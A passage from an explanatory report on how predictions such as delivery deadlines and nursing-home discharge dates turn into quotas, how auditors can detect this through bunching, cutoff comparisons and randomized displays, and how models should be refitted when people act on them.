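All three became quotas or something close to it, so a feature they share isn't necessarily a cause. Comparing a number that carried consequences with a similar one that didn't would be more informative. Delivery platforms come close to providing this comparison, because they produced two delivery times for the same order. *Renwu* printed a screenshot in which the customer's app gave 19:12 as the expected arrival, while the rider's deadline was 19:45. The platform treated the rider as late only after 19:45. The earlier time was meant as an estimate, but it became a target too, because customers started calling and complaining once it had passed, and complaints could count against a rider.

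The same problem could weaken the new rule on red lights. In *骑手不需再为等灯延时买单* (韩, 2026), a Meituan manager says the pause changes the time used to assess riders, not the estimate shown to customers. Sixth Tone, however, reported that platforms would adjust the customer's estimate too. If they don't, a rider who waits at red lights may meet the platform's time limit but anger a customer by arriving later than estimated.

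These examples support the idea that a forecast becomes a quota when somebody counts deviations from it and penalizes them. This is partly true by definition, since people can only penalize deviations they notice.

The amount of control people have over an outcome affects how they respond to a quota more than it affects whether they face one. Riders were held responsible for kitchen delays they couldn't control. People who control only part of an outcome have to use that part to make up for problems in the rest, so a rider may run a red light when a kitchen is late. The Chicago case suggests that control can also make a target beneficial, if the people judged have a good way to reach it and somebody checks a later outcome.

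If people benefit from missing a forecast in one direction, that incentive probably determines which way outcomes move. But a forecast doesn't seem to need a one-sided incentive to become a target. Japanese hospitals plan discharges around a national date, and their daily payments can give them reasons to avoid discharging patients much earlier or later. None of the cases includes equal penalties for being early and late, so it is conjecture that balanced penalties would prevent harm. They might just make everyone aim for the exact number.

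A quota doesn't have to apply to individuals either. The readmissions program uses an average over many patients, which leaves room for one who needs more care, while a deadline for every order leaves the rider very little. Precise individual numbers therefore probably put more pressure on each case, but no study here tests this by changing only the precision. Shanghai's regulator says platforms have replaced exact arrival times with ranges. But if a platform promises delivery between 12:30 and 12:40 and penalizes riders at 12:41, the range works much like a 12:40 deadline.

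A forecast can become a quota even when people can contest it. Hospitals get 30 days to check how CMS calculated their penalty, and they can hire lawyers and statisticians, but they still face the quota. Riders were in a weaker position. They could not rate the restaurants that rated them, and one rider told Seow and Zhang that it was "useless to complain." Making it easier to object would probably catch more individual errors, but it is uncertain whether it would also lead managers to set more realistic deadlines.

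A quota doesn't require feedback into the next model either. Chicago kept the same definition as more students met it, so a school that got more students through algebra didn't make the following year's standard harder. But feedback can tighten a quota without anyone deciding to. For example, a rider who saved five minutes by riding against traffic may have helped to shorten the next rider's deadline.

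### When people are allowed to override the number

Organizations often say that staff may depart from a prediction. This can be true even when they enforce a quota, because the permission usually applies to a single case and the quota to the total. NaviHealth's coordinators, for example, could approve extra days for any patient, but their performance goal covered all their patients together.

A Meituan rider described to *Renwu* a bonus scheme that paid freelance riders 140 yuan for delivering 140 orders in a week with at least 97% on time. A rider could be late on any four of those orders, for example by waiting at red lights, and still get the bonus. A fifth late order put all 140 yuan at risk, although the fee for a delivery was usually only a few yuan. To get back to 97%, the rider would have had to make another 27 deliveries that week, all on time.

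Freelance riders could also refuse an order if the deadline looked impossible, but if they refused too many, the platform limited the orders they could choose from. A rider might therefore accept a bad deadline to keep the chance of better orders later, and the platform would record only that the rider had agreed to it.

Doctors have more authority than riders, but the readmissions program gives their hospitals a similar reason to limit exceptions. A doctor can readmit a woman whose heart failure has worsened, but her return counts even if it is medically justified. It raises the hospital's ratio unless the model's expected readmission rate for patients like her is already that high.

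The pause at red lights works differently because the platform detects the wait and moves the deadline, so the rider doesn't have to ask for more time or use up one of a limited number of exceptions. Even ten red lights in a shift bring a rider no closer to losing a bonus, provided the platform doesn't fill the extra minutes with more orders.

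## How can one tell that the target is changing the outcome?

When staff comply with a model's predictions, their compliance makes its error shrink. The usual way to monitor a deployed model, which is to track its error and retrain it if the error grows, therefore works badly. When the insurer in the earlier example sent ten nursing home patients home by day 17, the average error halved, so an alarm for rising error would not have gone off.

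*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) simulated a stream of cases in which a model's predictions made similar cases more common, and tested two standard programs for detecting changes in data. One raises an alarm when a model's error rises, and it missed the change in every scenario because the error was falling. The other tracks the data and caught all but the weakest effects of the model, but it can't distinguish a change that the model caused from one that would have happened anyway. A shrinking spread in patients' stays is ambiguous in the same way, since new treatment guidelines could also make stays more alike.

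### A better score and more deaths

Medical researchers often judge a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients who will have an outcome above patients who won't. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can keep or improve its AUC after deployment while its use harms patients.

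Their example is a cancer center that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and continues treating only the patients with better predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumors, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones.

Suppose the center has 100 patients with slow tumors and 100 with fast tumors. While everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow tumors and 50 with fast tumors survive six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to slow tumors, but without it only 30 patients with fast tumors survive. When a model gives only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the better prediction and the share of non-survivors who had the worse one. Before the change, these shares are 70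 of 120 and 50 of 80, so the AUC is 0.60. Afterward, both are 70 of 100, so the AUC is 0.70. Twenty more patients have died, and the AUC has risen because the model had predicted worse survival for all of them.

A model's accuracy can also fall because doctors used its predictions to help patients. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment, and doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 15 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. If a hospital withdrew the model because its AUC had fallen, heart attacks would rise again.

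In simple settings like these, one can tell from the direction the AUC moved whether using the model did harm, but only if one also knows whom doctors treated before and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. The proof covers a single yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, so it can't be applied directly to nursing home stays.

Calibration is a more useful warning sign. The cancer model predicted that 50% of patients with fast tumors would survive, and now only 30% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that, in the same simple setting, if a model was well calibrated on the old data and stays so after deployment, its use has not changed outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or the change in treatment has no effect. A loss of calibration can therefore be the first sign that people are acting on the predictions,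 though an aging population could also cause it.

Refitting the model, the usual response to lost calibration, would make things worse here. The model would then predict 30% survival for fast tumors, which is now correct. That would restore calibration, but the center would go on withholding a treatment that works.

To find out whether a target is changing outcomes, an auditor has to compare patients who are alike except for their targets. Sometimes a simple chart of discharge dates is enough to suggest an answer.

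### Bunching at a payment threshold

The best evidence of this kind comes from American long-term care hospitals, which treat very sick patients for an average of more than 25 days. Medicare pays them by the day until a patient's stay passes a threshold, then pays a lump sum for the whole stay and nothing for further days. The threshold is five-sixths of the previous year's geometric mean stay for patients in the same diagnosis-related group. If that mean is 27 days, the threshold is 22.5 days, so the hospital gets the full payment from day 23.

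Medicare set the threshold to stop hospitals from collecting the lump sum for very short stays, but the daily payments before the threshold added up to much less than the lump sum. *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2018) estimates that between 2007 and 2012 hospitals received about $1,380 a day before the threshold and an extra $13,625 on the day a patient reached it, which people in the industry called the "magic day".

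Researchers test for bunching by counting how many patients leave on each day before and after the threshold and looking for a jump. In this case, the share of patients leaving rose from about 2% a day to 9% on the day of the threshold and stayed high for about another week. Eliason, Grieco and colleagues (2017) found in *Strategic Patient Discharge* that 25.7% of patients left in the three days after crossing the threshold, compared with 6.8% in the three days before.

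A jump alone doesn't prove that money caused it. Medicare calculates the threshold from past stays, so many patients might be ready to leave at around that time anyway. Eliason and colleagues therefore checked whether the jump moved with the threshold among patients who had needed a ventilator for more than four days. In 2002, before the lump sum existed, there was no jump. In 2004 the threshold and the jump were both at day 30, and by 2013 both had moved to day 27. It is hard to think of a medical reason for patients to recover on the exact day set by Medicare's formula each year.

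Hospitals sent 6.1 times as many of these patients home on the threshold day as on the day before. The number who died was the same on both days, as one would expect, since a hospital can choose when to discharge a patient but not when the patient dies.

Some hospitals responded more strongly than others. At for-profit hospitals, 9.2 times as many ventilator patients left on the threshold day as on the day before, compared with 4.6 times at nonprofit ones. When one of the two largest chains bought a hospital, the ratio there rose from 8.7 to 15.1. In 2007 a Medicare inspector found that a case manager in Kansas had refused to discharge a patient whose doctor and family wanted her to leave. The hospital had calculated that discharging her when they asked would cost it $3,853.52.

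### Which patients stayed longer

The hospitals mostly held on to patients who were neither very well nor very ill. Einav and colleagues found that the patients who left before the threshold were mainly the healthiest, who went home or to a nursing facility, and the sickest, who went back to an ordinary hospital or into a hospice. The spike consisted largely of patients in between. They went to the same places as the healthy early leavers, but their later care cost Medicare about $20,000, compared with $10,000 for the healthy early leavers.

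About 30% of long-term care hospital patients die within 90 days of admission, so any serious harm would probably show up in the death rate. Einav and colleagues found no change in deaths around the threshold, counting deaths both in the hospital and after discharge. They also studied small year-to-year changes in the threshold. When it moved one day later, the average stay grew by 0.3 days, with no detectable effect on mortality. Their estimates make it unlikely that an extra day in the hospital raises 90-day mortality by more than 1.8% of its usual level, or lowers it by more than 4.3%. They could not measure infections or other nonfatal harm in a comparable way.

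The extra days probably did patients little good either. In a follow-up, *Long-Term Care Hospitals*, Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2023) found that most of these patients would otherwise have gone to a nursing facility, and that they did no better, and sometimes worse, in a long-term care hospital.

### What a smoother payment would do

Both teams built models of hospitals' decisions to estimate what would happen without the jump. The table gives Einav and colleagues' results for three schedules in which payments rise steadily to a maximum.

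| Schedule | Daily rate | Maximum payment | Average stay | Medicare's total cost | Hospital's profit per stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, with a jump | $1,380 | $34,319 | – | – | $6,518 |
| Higher daily rate | $2,145 | $34,319 | 1.9 days shorter | About the same | $8,991 |
| Lower maximum | $1,380 | $22,074 | 4.5 days shorter | 26% lower | Loss of $407 |
| Compromise | $1,931 | $32,830 | 1.8 days shorter | 4.4% lower | $6,876 |

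The compromise leaves both Medicare and the hospitals better off, because hospitals no longer spend money keeping patients until the magic day. The lower maximum saves much more, but hospitals that lose money on every patient might close or cut back on care, which the model doesn't cover.

Payment can still influence how long patients stay when there is no jump in discharges. The same model predicts that if Medicare paid hospitals their estimated cost for each day, for up to 60 days, patients would stay about 13 days longer than they do now. Eliason and colleagues similarly estimate that paying hospitals their costs plus 5% would eliminate the spike and lengthen stays. A chart of discharges under either system would show no jump, so although bunching is good evidence that payment influences stays, its absence doesn't rule that influence out.

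### Bunching at a predicted date

Predicted discharge dates differ between patients, so an auditor would count days from each patient's own prediction. Some patients will leave on the predicted day even if nobody acts on the prediction, and more will if the model is good. Suppose stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 8 days. Of 1,000 patients, about 50 would leave on the predicted day, about 50 the day before, and about 50 the day after. If 250 leave on the predicted day and only 50 on each adjacent day, the model's accuracy is not a plausible explanation.

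The auditor also has to rule out other deadlines. For patients in traditional Medicare, the first 20 days in a nursing facility are free, and from day 21 they pay more than $150 a day. *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities* reports that many more patients leave on day 20 as a result. If most predictions are close to 20 days, the auditor could easily mistake this spike for an effect of the model. Separating patients by prediction helps distinguish the two causes. If patients with a prediction of 17 days leave on day 17 and those with a prediction of 23 leave on day 23, staff are probably following the predictions. If both groups leave on day 20, the copayment is probably the cause.

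This chart may show nothing if staff have a goal for their patients' total days, because a case manager can meet that goal without sending anyone home on the predicted day. The auditor should then look for bunching among the totals. For a case manager with 27 patients and an average prediction of 17 days, chance alone would put the total between zero and 1% above the projection only about 4% of the time. If a quarter of case managers finish in that range, just inside a 1% limit, they are very likely managing stays to meet it.

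### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

When an organization treats people differently based on whether a prediction about them is above or below a cutoff, one can compare the people just on either side of it, who are nearly identical. Suppose schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 75%. If students just below the cutoff graduate noticeably more often than those just above it, the help is the most likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

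Wisconsin's public schools use a system that predicts which students may not graduate on time. Farina and Perdomo cite it as an example of a jump in graduation at the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues were more cautious in their 2023 evaluation, which used nearly a decade of data. They found that the system ranked students accurately by risk and may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

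The Wisconsin case shows that a system can rank students well without changing what happens to them, perhaps because schools have little extra help to offer. It also shows that this test needs many cases, because only people close to the cutoff are useful. Suppose about 80% of students graduate and the auditor has 500 students close to the cutoff on each side. The two graduation rates would typically differ by 2.5 percentage points by chance alone, so the auditor could easily miss a true effect of 3 points. With 5,000 students on each side, the typical chance difference would be only 0.8 points.

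The comparison also fails if someone can choose which side of the cutoff a person falls on. If a school knows that a few more recorded absences would get a student extra help, students just below the cutoff may be the ones whose teachers cared enough to record their absences. An unusually large number of students just on one side is a sign of this, so the auditor should check for it before comparing outcomes. Even when the comparison is valid, the result applies only to people near the cutoff, so it is weak evidence about a student with a 30% chance of graduating.

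### Varying the prediction on purpose

The most reliable test is to randomly vary the prediction staff see. An insurer could show staff the model's prediction for a random half of its patients and a prediction one day longer for the other half. Because the split is random, the two groups should need the same care on average. If patients with the longer prediction stay 0.8 days longer on average, each extra day of prediction adds 0.8 days to the stay, which is the pull *a* in the earlier example of case managers. With 2,000 patients in each group and a standard deviation of 8 days, chance alone would typically make the average stays differ by only a quarter of a day.

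Adding a day to the predicted stay is safer than subtracting one, which might cause patients to be sent home too soon. Withholding the prediction from a holdout group of patients would measure the effect of having a prediction at all.

Randomizing staff may be better than randomizing patients, because a nurse who sees predictions for half of her patients will soon have a good idea of what the model would predict for the rest. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the best test is a cluster randomized trial, in which some caregivers are randomly given access to the model and the others work without it. The difference in outcomes between the two groups' patients shows whether the model helps or harms.

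The test has to change the goal managers hold staff to, as well as the number displayed on the screen. If managers still judge staff against the model's original predictions, adding a day to the number on the screen may have no effect, and the insurer could wrongly conclude that the predictions don't influence care.

### The checkerboard method

Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a test called CheckerBoard for systems that sort a continuous stream of cases into two classes, such as loans to approve or refuse. It replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern and checks whether the data follow the pattern.

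1. Divide the cases into groups by some characteristic, such as applicants under and over 40. Predict one class for everyone in the first group and the other class for everyone in the second.
2. After a set number of cases, normally 1,000, swap the predictions. Continue swapping after each further 1,000.
3. For each period, compare the first 100 cases with the last 100 and record which kinds of cases have become more or less common. Keep the changes for correct predictions separate from those for incorrect ones.
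4. Use a statistical test to see whether the two sets of changes differ by more than chance would explain.

Swapping approval rules helps separate their effect from other causes. Suppose a lender approves everyone under 40 for 1,000 applications, then everyone over 40 for the next 1,000. If approvals attract similar applicants, the share of younger applicants will rise in the first period and fall in the second. An advertising campaign might also bring in younger applicants, but its effect would be unlikely to reverse each time the lender swapped rules.

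The researchers tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases and repeated each setting 50 times. It usually detected strong effects and missed weak ones. In one set of runs, where predictions made similar cases rarer, it detected the weakest effect only 4% of the time, an effect ten times as strong half the time, and one a hundred times as strong every time. It also worked fairly well despite changes that the predictions didn't cause, unless those changes happened more often than the swaps.

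When the predictions had no effect, the method still gave false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the setting. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this rate low, but they had set the statistical test so that chance should produce a false alarm only about 1% of the time for each class. At the highest rate, 10 of 50 runs gave false alarms, so an auditor should not rely on a single positive result.

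Nobody had tried the method on a real system when the paper appeared. The researchers tested it on three real datasets, on drinking water, loans and credit card fraud, but had to add the influence of predictions artificially. The method worked almost perfectly on the water and loan data but failed on the fraud data. Only 0.17% of the transactions in that dataset were fraudulent, so the method may be of little use for predicting rare events.

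The test also works best before the model has been in use for long. When an ordinary model handled even a quarter of the simulated cases, the detection rate dropped noticeably, because the model quickly brought the data to a stable state, after which its predictions no longer changed anything the test could measure. An insurer that has used a model for years may already have reached that point.

The main drawback is that the organization has to make predictions it has no reason to believe. This may be acceptable for video recommendations, but a hospital can't classify patients to fit a pattern and treat them accordingly. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that another method is needed where deliberate errors would be unethical.

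The simulations also changed which cases arrived, whereas a discharge target mainly changes what happens to patients who are already there. Fybish and Susnjak call the first covariate shift and the second concept shift. Swapping could still be useful for nursing home stays. An insurer could add a day to every prediction in alternate months and see whether average stays rise and fall with the predictions. Each patient's prediction would still be related to their condition.

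### Learning from logged predictions

Auditors often have only the records of what an organization has already done. A good model predicts longer stays for patients who need them, so those patients would stay longer even if nobody had looked at the predictions. A correlation between predicted and actual stays in the records therefore doesn't show that the predictions changed how long patients stayed.

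It is hard to tell whether a prediction changes how long patients stay, because most models always give the same prediction to patients with the same characteristics. Suppose everyone with a certain profile is predicted to stay 17 days, and they stay 17.6 days on average. They may need 17.6 days and the prediction has no influence, or they may need 20 days and staff move each stay 80% of the way to the prediction, which also gives 17.6. More records of the same kind won't show which is true, since no patient with this profile ever had a different prediction.

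Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, identify three situations in which ordinary records can separate the two explanations.

It is easiest to tell whether the target is changing the outcome when the predictions already contain some randomness. For example, developers sometimes add random noise to protect privacy, so similar patients get slightly different predictions. This is as good as an experiment, provided the organization recorded the predictions.

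Rounding can also help. If software predicts stays of 16.4 and 16.6 days for two groups of patients, their needs are probably almost the same, but staff who see only whole days will see 16 and 17. If the second group stays most of a day longer, the displayed number is the likely cause. Rounding creates many small cutoffs, so an auditor can repeat the comparison made at the schools' cutoff across the full range of predicted stays.

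Finally, a target's influence can be detected when the model is more complicated than the relationship it predicts. Because of a chance pattern in its training data, a model might predict hospital stays two days longer for 81-year-olds than for people aged 80 or 82. There is no medical reason for that difference, so if 81-year-olds then do stay longer, the prediction is probably influencing their care.

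In these situations, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict outcomes from both the patient's characteristics and the first model's prediction. The second model can estimate the effects of a replacement for the first before anyone deploys it. Their analysis assumes that each prediction affects only the person it is about. A goal for total days breaks this assumption, because one patient's long stay creates pressure to shorten other patients' stays.

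An auditor can also compare outcomes before and after a model changes. Suppose a new version predicts hospital stays that are three days shorter for hip fractures and unchanged for strokes. If hip-fracture stays then fall by 2.4 days and stroke stays don't change, staff are probably following the predictions. The main risk is that hip-fracture stays were already falling, which led the new version to predict shorter ones. The auditor would need to check whether the drop began before staff started using the new version.

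### What an auditor should ask for

These tests require the predictions that staff saw and the date of each one. If the software updates its predictions every day, the auditor needs all the versions, not only the last one before discharge. None of the tests requires the model's source code, which the plaintiffs in the Lokken case tried and failed to get.

The auditor should also ask for every override, including requests that managers refused, and for staff goals and the dates they changed. An auditor can use a change in goals to test whether the target affects the outcome. For example, an auditor could check whether NaviHealth case managers' totals moved closer to the projections after their goal reportedly became tighter in 2023, counting short stays the same way before and after.

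Finally, the auditor needs the actual stays, the reason each one ended, and what happened to patients later, such as whether they died, returned to hospital or won an appeal.

| Test | Records it needs most | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Bunching | Predictions shown and exact discharge dates | The prediction from another deadline on the same day |
| Comparison at a cutoff | Exact predictions, the cutoff and later outcomes | The prediction from anything else that starts at the same cutoff |
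| Random display | Which prediction each member of staff saw, and their goals | The displayed number from a norm that staff have already learned |
| Checkerboard | Every prediction and the date of each swap | A weak effect from none, or a past effect from none once the data are stable |
| Logged predictions | Patients' characteristics, predictions and stays | The prediction from the patient's needs, unless similar patients got different predictions |

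Showing that a target changes how long patients stay in the hospital is much easier than showing that it harms them. A few thousand patients are enough to detect a strong shift in discharges toward the predicted date. A randomized trial would need about 380,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting two extra deaths per 1,000, as in the earlier estimate for unstable discharges. An auditor will therefore usually have to look for more common harms, such as patients going home unable to reach the bathroom alone.

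## How should a model be built and updated if people will act on its predictions?

An audit can show that staff have been following a model's predictions, but by then some patients may already have gone home too early. Developers who expect people to act on a model can reduce this risk beforehand, starting with their choice of what the model predicts.

### Stay, recovery or outcome

Length of stay is the easiest thing to predict because insurers and hospitals already record it, but it depends on family help, money and insurance rules as well as the patient's needs. *Medicare SNF Payment Policy*, from the health policy institute Penn LDI, reports that discharges from nursing homes rise by 60% between days 19 and 20, just before traditional Medicare's copayment starts. *Comparing post-acute rehabilitation use, length of stay, and outcomes* found that hip-fracture patients in Medicare Advantage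 spent 5 fewer days in nursing homes than comparable patients in traditional Medicare, and did as well or better. A model trained on either group's stays could predict the wrong discharge date for the other group, even for patients with the same needs.

A developer could instead predict recovery, such as the day a patient can dress and get to the bathroom alone. Stopping payment on day 17 doesn't make anyone able to walk, so the developer can still find the model's errors by assessing every patient regularly, including after discharge. Suppose three patients recover on days 10, 20 and 30, but all leave by day 20. If the developer drops the third because nobody recorded her recovery, the average recovery time falls from 20 days to 15. A recovery date also doesn't show whether a patient could safely finish recovering at home.

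The most useful prediction for someone choosing a patient's discharge date is what would happen if the patient left on each possible date. A woman's chance of returning to hospital within 30 days might be 20% if she leaves on day 14, 15% on day 17 and 14% on day 20. Keeping her until day 17 would then lower her risk by five percentage points, but three more days would lower it by only one more point.

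This is a causal question. In symbols, the developer wants the average of *Y* given *X* = *x* and do(*D* = *d*), where *Y* is the outcome, *X* describes the patient and *D* is the discharge date. The "do" means that somebody sets the date to *d*, whereas ordinary records show only who happened to leave then. *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025) lists three standard assumptions for answering such questions from records. Applied to discharge, they are:

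- **Consistency.** A patient who left on day 14 had the outcome she would have had if someone had set that date. This is doubtful if some patients went home to a visiting nurse and others to an empty house.
- **Positivity.** Similar patients have left on each of the dates in question. If an insurer sent everyone home by day 17, its records can't show what happens on day 20.
- **Sequential ignorability.** On each day, the records include everything that affected both whether the patient left and how she would do later.

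The last assumption often fails because sicker patients stay longer. *Evaluation of the association of length of stay in hospital and outcomes* covers 32,270 discharges from one British hospital. Patients who stayed more than 4.3 days had 2.32 times the odds of one readmission compared with those who stayed 1.2 to 4.3 days, after adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness. A model that treated this association as causal would predict that discharging patients sooner reduces readmissions.

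Medicare's copayment allows a better comparison because some patients arrive at a nursing home having already used part of their 20 free days. They reach the copayment sooner, for reasons that have less to do with their current health. *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities* used this difference to estimate that a stay one day shorter raised readmissions within 30 days of leaving hospital by 1.5 percentage points. The estimate applies only to patients who left because of the copayment.

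Another study of cost-sharing found no increase in hospitalizations, deaths or injuries from falls, even when stays were more than a week shorter, according to Home Health Care News' *Shorter SNF Stays Could Mean More Room for Home Based Care* (2021). Its results may differ from the first study's partly because the patients were different. In the first study, 29% of patients returned to hospital within 30 days, about twice the rate for nursing home admissions generally. *Newborn Length of Stay and Risk of Readmission* likewise found no overall benefit from longer stays, but among late preterm babies born vaginally, an extra day was associated with a fall in readmissions from 11.4% to 10.0%. A developer therefore can't assume that the average effect applies to every patient.

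Asking about small changes makes the positivity assumption easier to meet. *Average Response Curves for Treatment Time in the Emergency Department* (2022) estimated what would happen if each patient's treatment were 15 or 30 minutes longer or shorter, and found no significant effect on return visits or readmissions.

A hospital that has never tried a policy has no records of the policy's effects. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) combines records with expert judgment to estimate them. It represents each patient's stay as a timeline in which an event can happen only after all the events it depends on. If a patient can't leave without a heart scan, ready on day 3, and a nursing home place, ready on day 5, getting the scan a day sooner doesn't shorten the stay. Experts, or a language model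 in their place, estimate how the policy would change the events it directly affects, and a statistical model estimates the later ones. For eleven proposed changes at one hospital, the language model's estimates agreed closely with the experts'. But the method only estimates days saved, so the hospital would still have to find out how patients fared.

### A number, a range or reasons

Suppose the model predicts a stay of 17 days, and actual stays typically vary by 8 days around the prediction. The screen could show "17 days" or "7 to 27 days", a range that would cover about 80% of similar patients. The range makes it harder to treat day 18 as a failure. The screen could also list reasons this patient may need longer, such as new confusion or a home with stairs, which would help a nurse answer NaviHealth's question about why a patient would be any different.

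A predicted range depends on the stays used to fit it. In the earlier example where staff moved each stay 80% of the way to the prediction, the standard deviation shrank from 8 days to 1.6. Refitting the range to those stays would narrow it to about 15 to 19 days, so the predictions would look more precise only because staff had followed them.

There is little evidence on how staff respond to such displays, and the experiments described here concern diagnosis, not discharge dates. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review published in 2026, found only two studies that tested showing clinicians how certain a tool was. In one, showing certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the tool was highly certain, possibly because they deferred to it. In the other, explanations of uncertain recommendations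 helped experts but not other users.

The wording of a range or probability may also matter. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) cites a skin cancer screening experiment in which people relied on a model more appropriately when it gave its uncertainty as a frequency. For discharge, that might mean "3 in 10 patients like this one stay longer than 21 days". The review also cites a study in which clinicians agreed with a tool more often when it gave an instruction than when it gave only information. So "Discharge on day 17" would probably produce more compliance than "similar patients stayed 17 days on average".

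An explanation can make people more confident in a decision without making the decision right. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%, while showing the tool's certainty made only a slight difference. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), which examines how people use sets of possible answers, warns against drawing general conclusions from any single experiment. An organization would therefore have to test a discharge display on its own staff while they work toward their usual goals.

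### Why refitting biases the next model

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions and identifies a drug as a risk. Suppose 30 of 100 patients who take the drug would have an emergency admission, compared with 10 of 100 similar patients who don't. Doctors see the high scores and stop the drug, and only 10 of the 100 have an emergency admission. If the developer fits a new model to the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions, the drug looks harmless. Doctors who rely on the new model have no reason to stop it, so 30 in 100 have an emergency admission again.

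Repeated refitting can settle on a prediction that is accurate but leads to a worse outcome than the first one did. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) consider a patient with a 50% risk if untreated and a 10% risk if treated. Suppose each percentage point in the score prompts enough treatment to lower the untreated risk by two-thirds of a point. With a first score of 50%, the risk falls to 17%. The refitted score is then 17%, so doctors do much less and the risk rises to 39%. The swings shrink with each refit until the score and the risk both settle at 30%. The score is then accurate, but the patient gets only half the possible reduction in risk, compared with five-sixths under the first score.

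If doctors respond more strongly, the scores can keep swinging, like the readmission predictions that prompted nurses' calls. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the model can worsen its actual performance.

Training only on patients who received a score but no treatment doesn't solve this, because doctors chose whom to leave untreated. A developer could try to model the treatments directly, but records rarely show how much a score influenced a doctor's decision.

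### Holding some patients out

A holdout group avoids the bias. Doctors treat these patients as usual without seeing their scores, and the developer trains the next model only on them. A larger group gives a more accurate model but leaves more people without the benefit of a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*),

where *N* is the number of patients, *n* is the number held out, *k*₁ is the average cost for a held-out patient and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for everyone else when the model has learned from *n* patients.

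Suppose there are 100,000 patients and 3% of those without a score have a heart attack. With scores from a perfect model, the rate would be 2%, and with scores from a model trained on *n* patients, it would be 2% + 10/*n*.

| Patients held out | Heart attacks in the holdout group | Heart attacks among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60 | 2,450 | 2,510 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 1,890 | 2,190 |
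| 40,000 | 1,200 | 1,215 | 2,415 |

The best group size is 10,000. If the population had four times as many patients, the best size would only double, to 20,000, because it grows with the square root of the population when a model's error falls this way. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise making the group slightly too large rather than too small, since a badly trained model harms everyone who gets a score.

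The researchers applied the method to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout size was about 10,300, or 2.6%. A second calculation gave about 13,300, with almost the same number of expected cases. Both figures are based partly on synthetic data, because they did not have the original patient records.

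One objection to using a holdout group is that doctors would be withholding useful information from some patients to benefit others. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) reply that without a holdout group, the updated scores get worse for everyone and may underestimate the risk of the patients most in need. Held-out patients can still get every treatment, and their doctors must still act in their best interests. But if missing a score could seriously harm someone, a holdout may be unjustifiable even with consent.

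Consent also affects who joins the held-out group. Volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may work badly for people who rarely volunteer. A random sample avoids this bias, but Chislett and colleagues acknowledge that asking its members for consent would probably bring it back. Holding out whole hospitals at random lets each doctor treat all their patients alike, but a patient's care then depends on where they live.

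If discharge dates are enforced, held-out patients could be better off, because no one would stop paying for their stay on the predicted day. The holdout works only if managers also exclude these patients from staff goals and staff don't apply to them what they have learned from other patients' predictions.

### Freezing the old data

A developer can also keep training on records from before the model's deployment, or never update it. This keeps the model's influence out of the data, but the records go out of date. If better surgery cuts the time patients need from 20 days to 12, a model trained on the old records will still predict 20, and a nursing home paid by the day could use that to justify eight unnecessary days. In simulations by Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, never updating performed worse as patients' risks changed. Updating on data the model had influenced was worse still, while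 updating with a holdout group continued to perform well.

Earlier decisions may have influenced the outcomes in the old records too. The researchers note that some women in the original pre-eclampsia data may have received treatment because their doctors were already worried about them. An insurer's records from before it bought a model could include stays that ended when an earlier reviewer refused payment.

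### Methods that anticipate the response

A developer can try to predict the model's influence on the data instead of keeping it out. The most ambitious approach is to minimize performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that results from deploying it. If the developer can simulate people's responses well, it can use the simulation to search for the best model, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain. Otherwise it has to estimate the responses, and any error in the estimate carries over into the choice of model.

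A simpler method gives the model each of its possible predictions as an input, so that it can estimate what would happen after each one. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) found that the results depend heavily on the rule for choosing among the predictions. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of readmission if labeled "high risk", because a nurse then calls, and a 20% chance if labeled "low risk", because no nurse calls. If the rule is to choose the label most likely to be correct, the model predicts "low risk", which is right 80% of the time. If the rule is to choose the label that leads to fewer readmissions, it predicts "high risk", which halves readmissions but is wrong 90% of the time.

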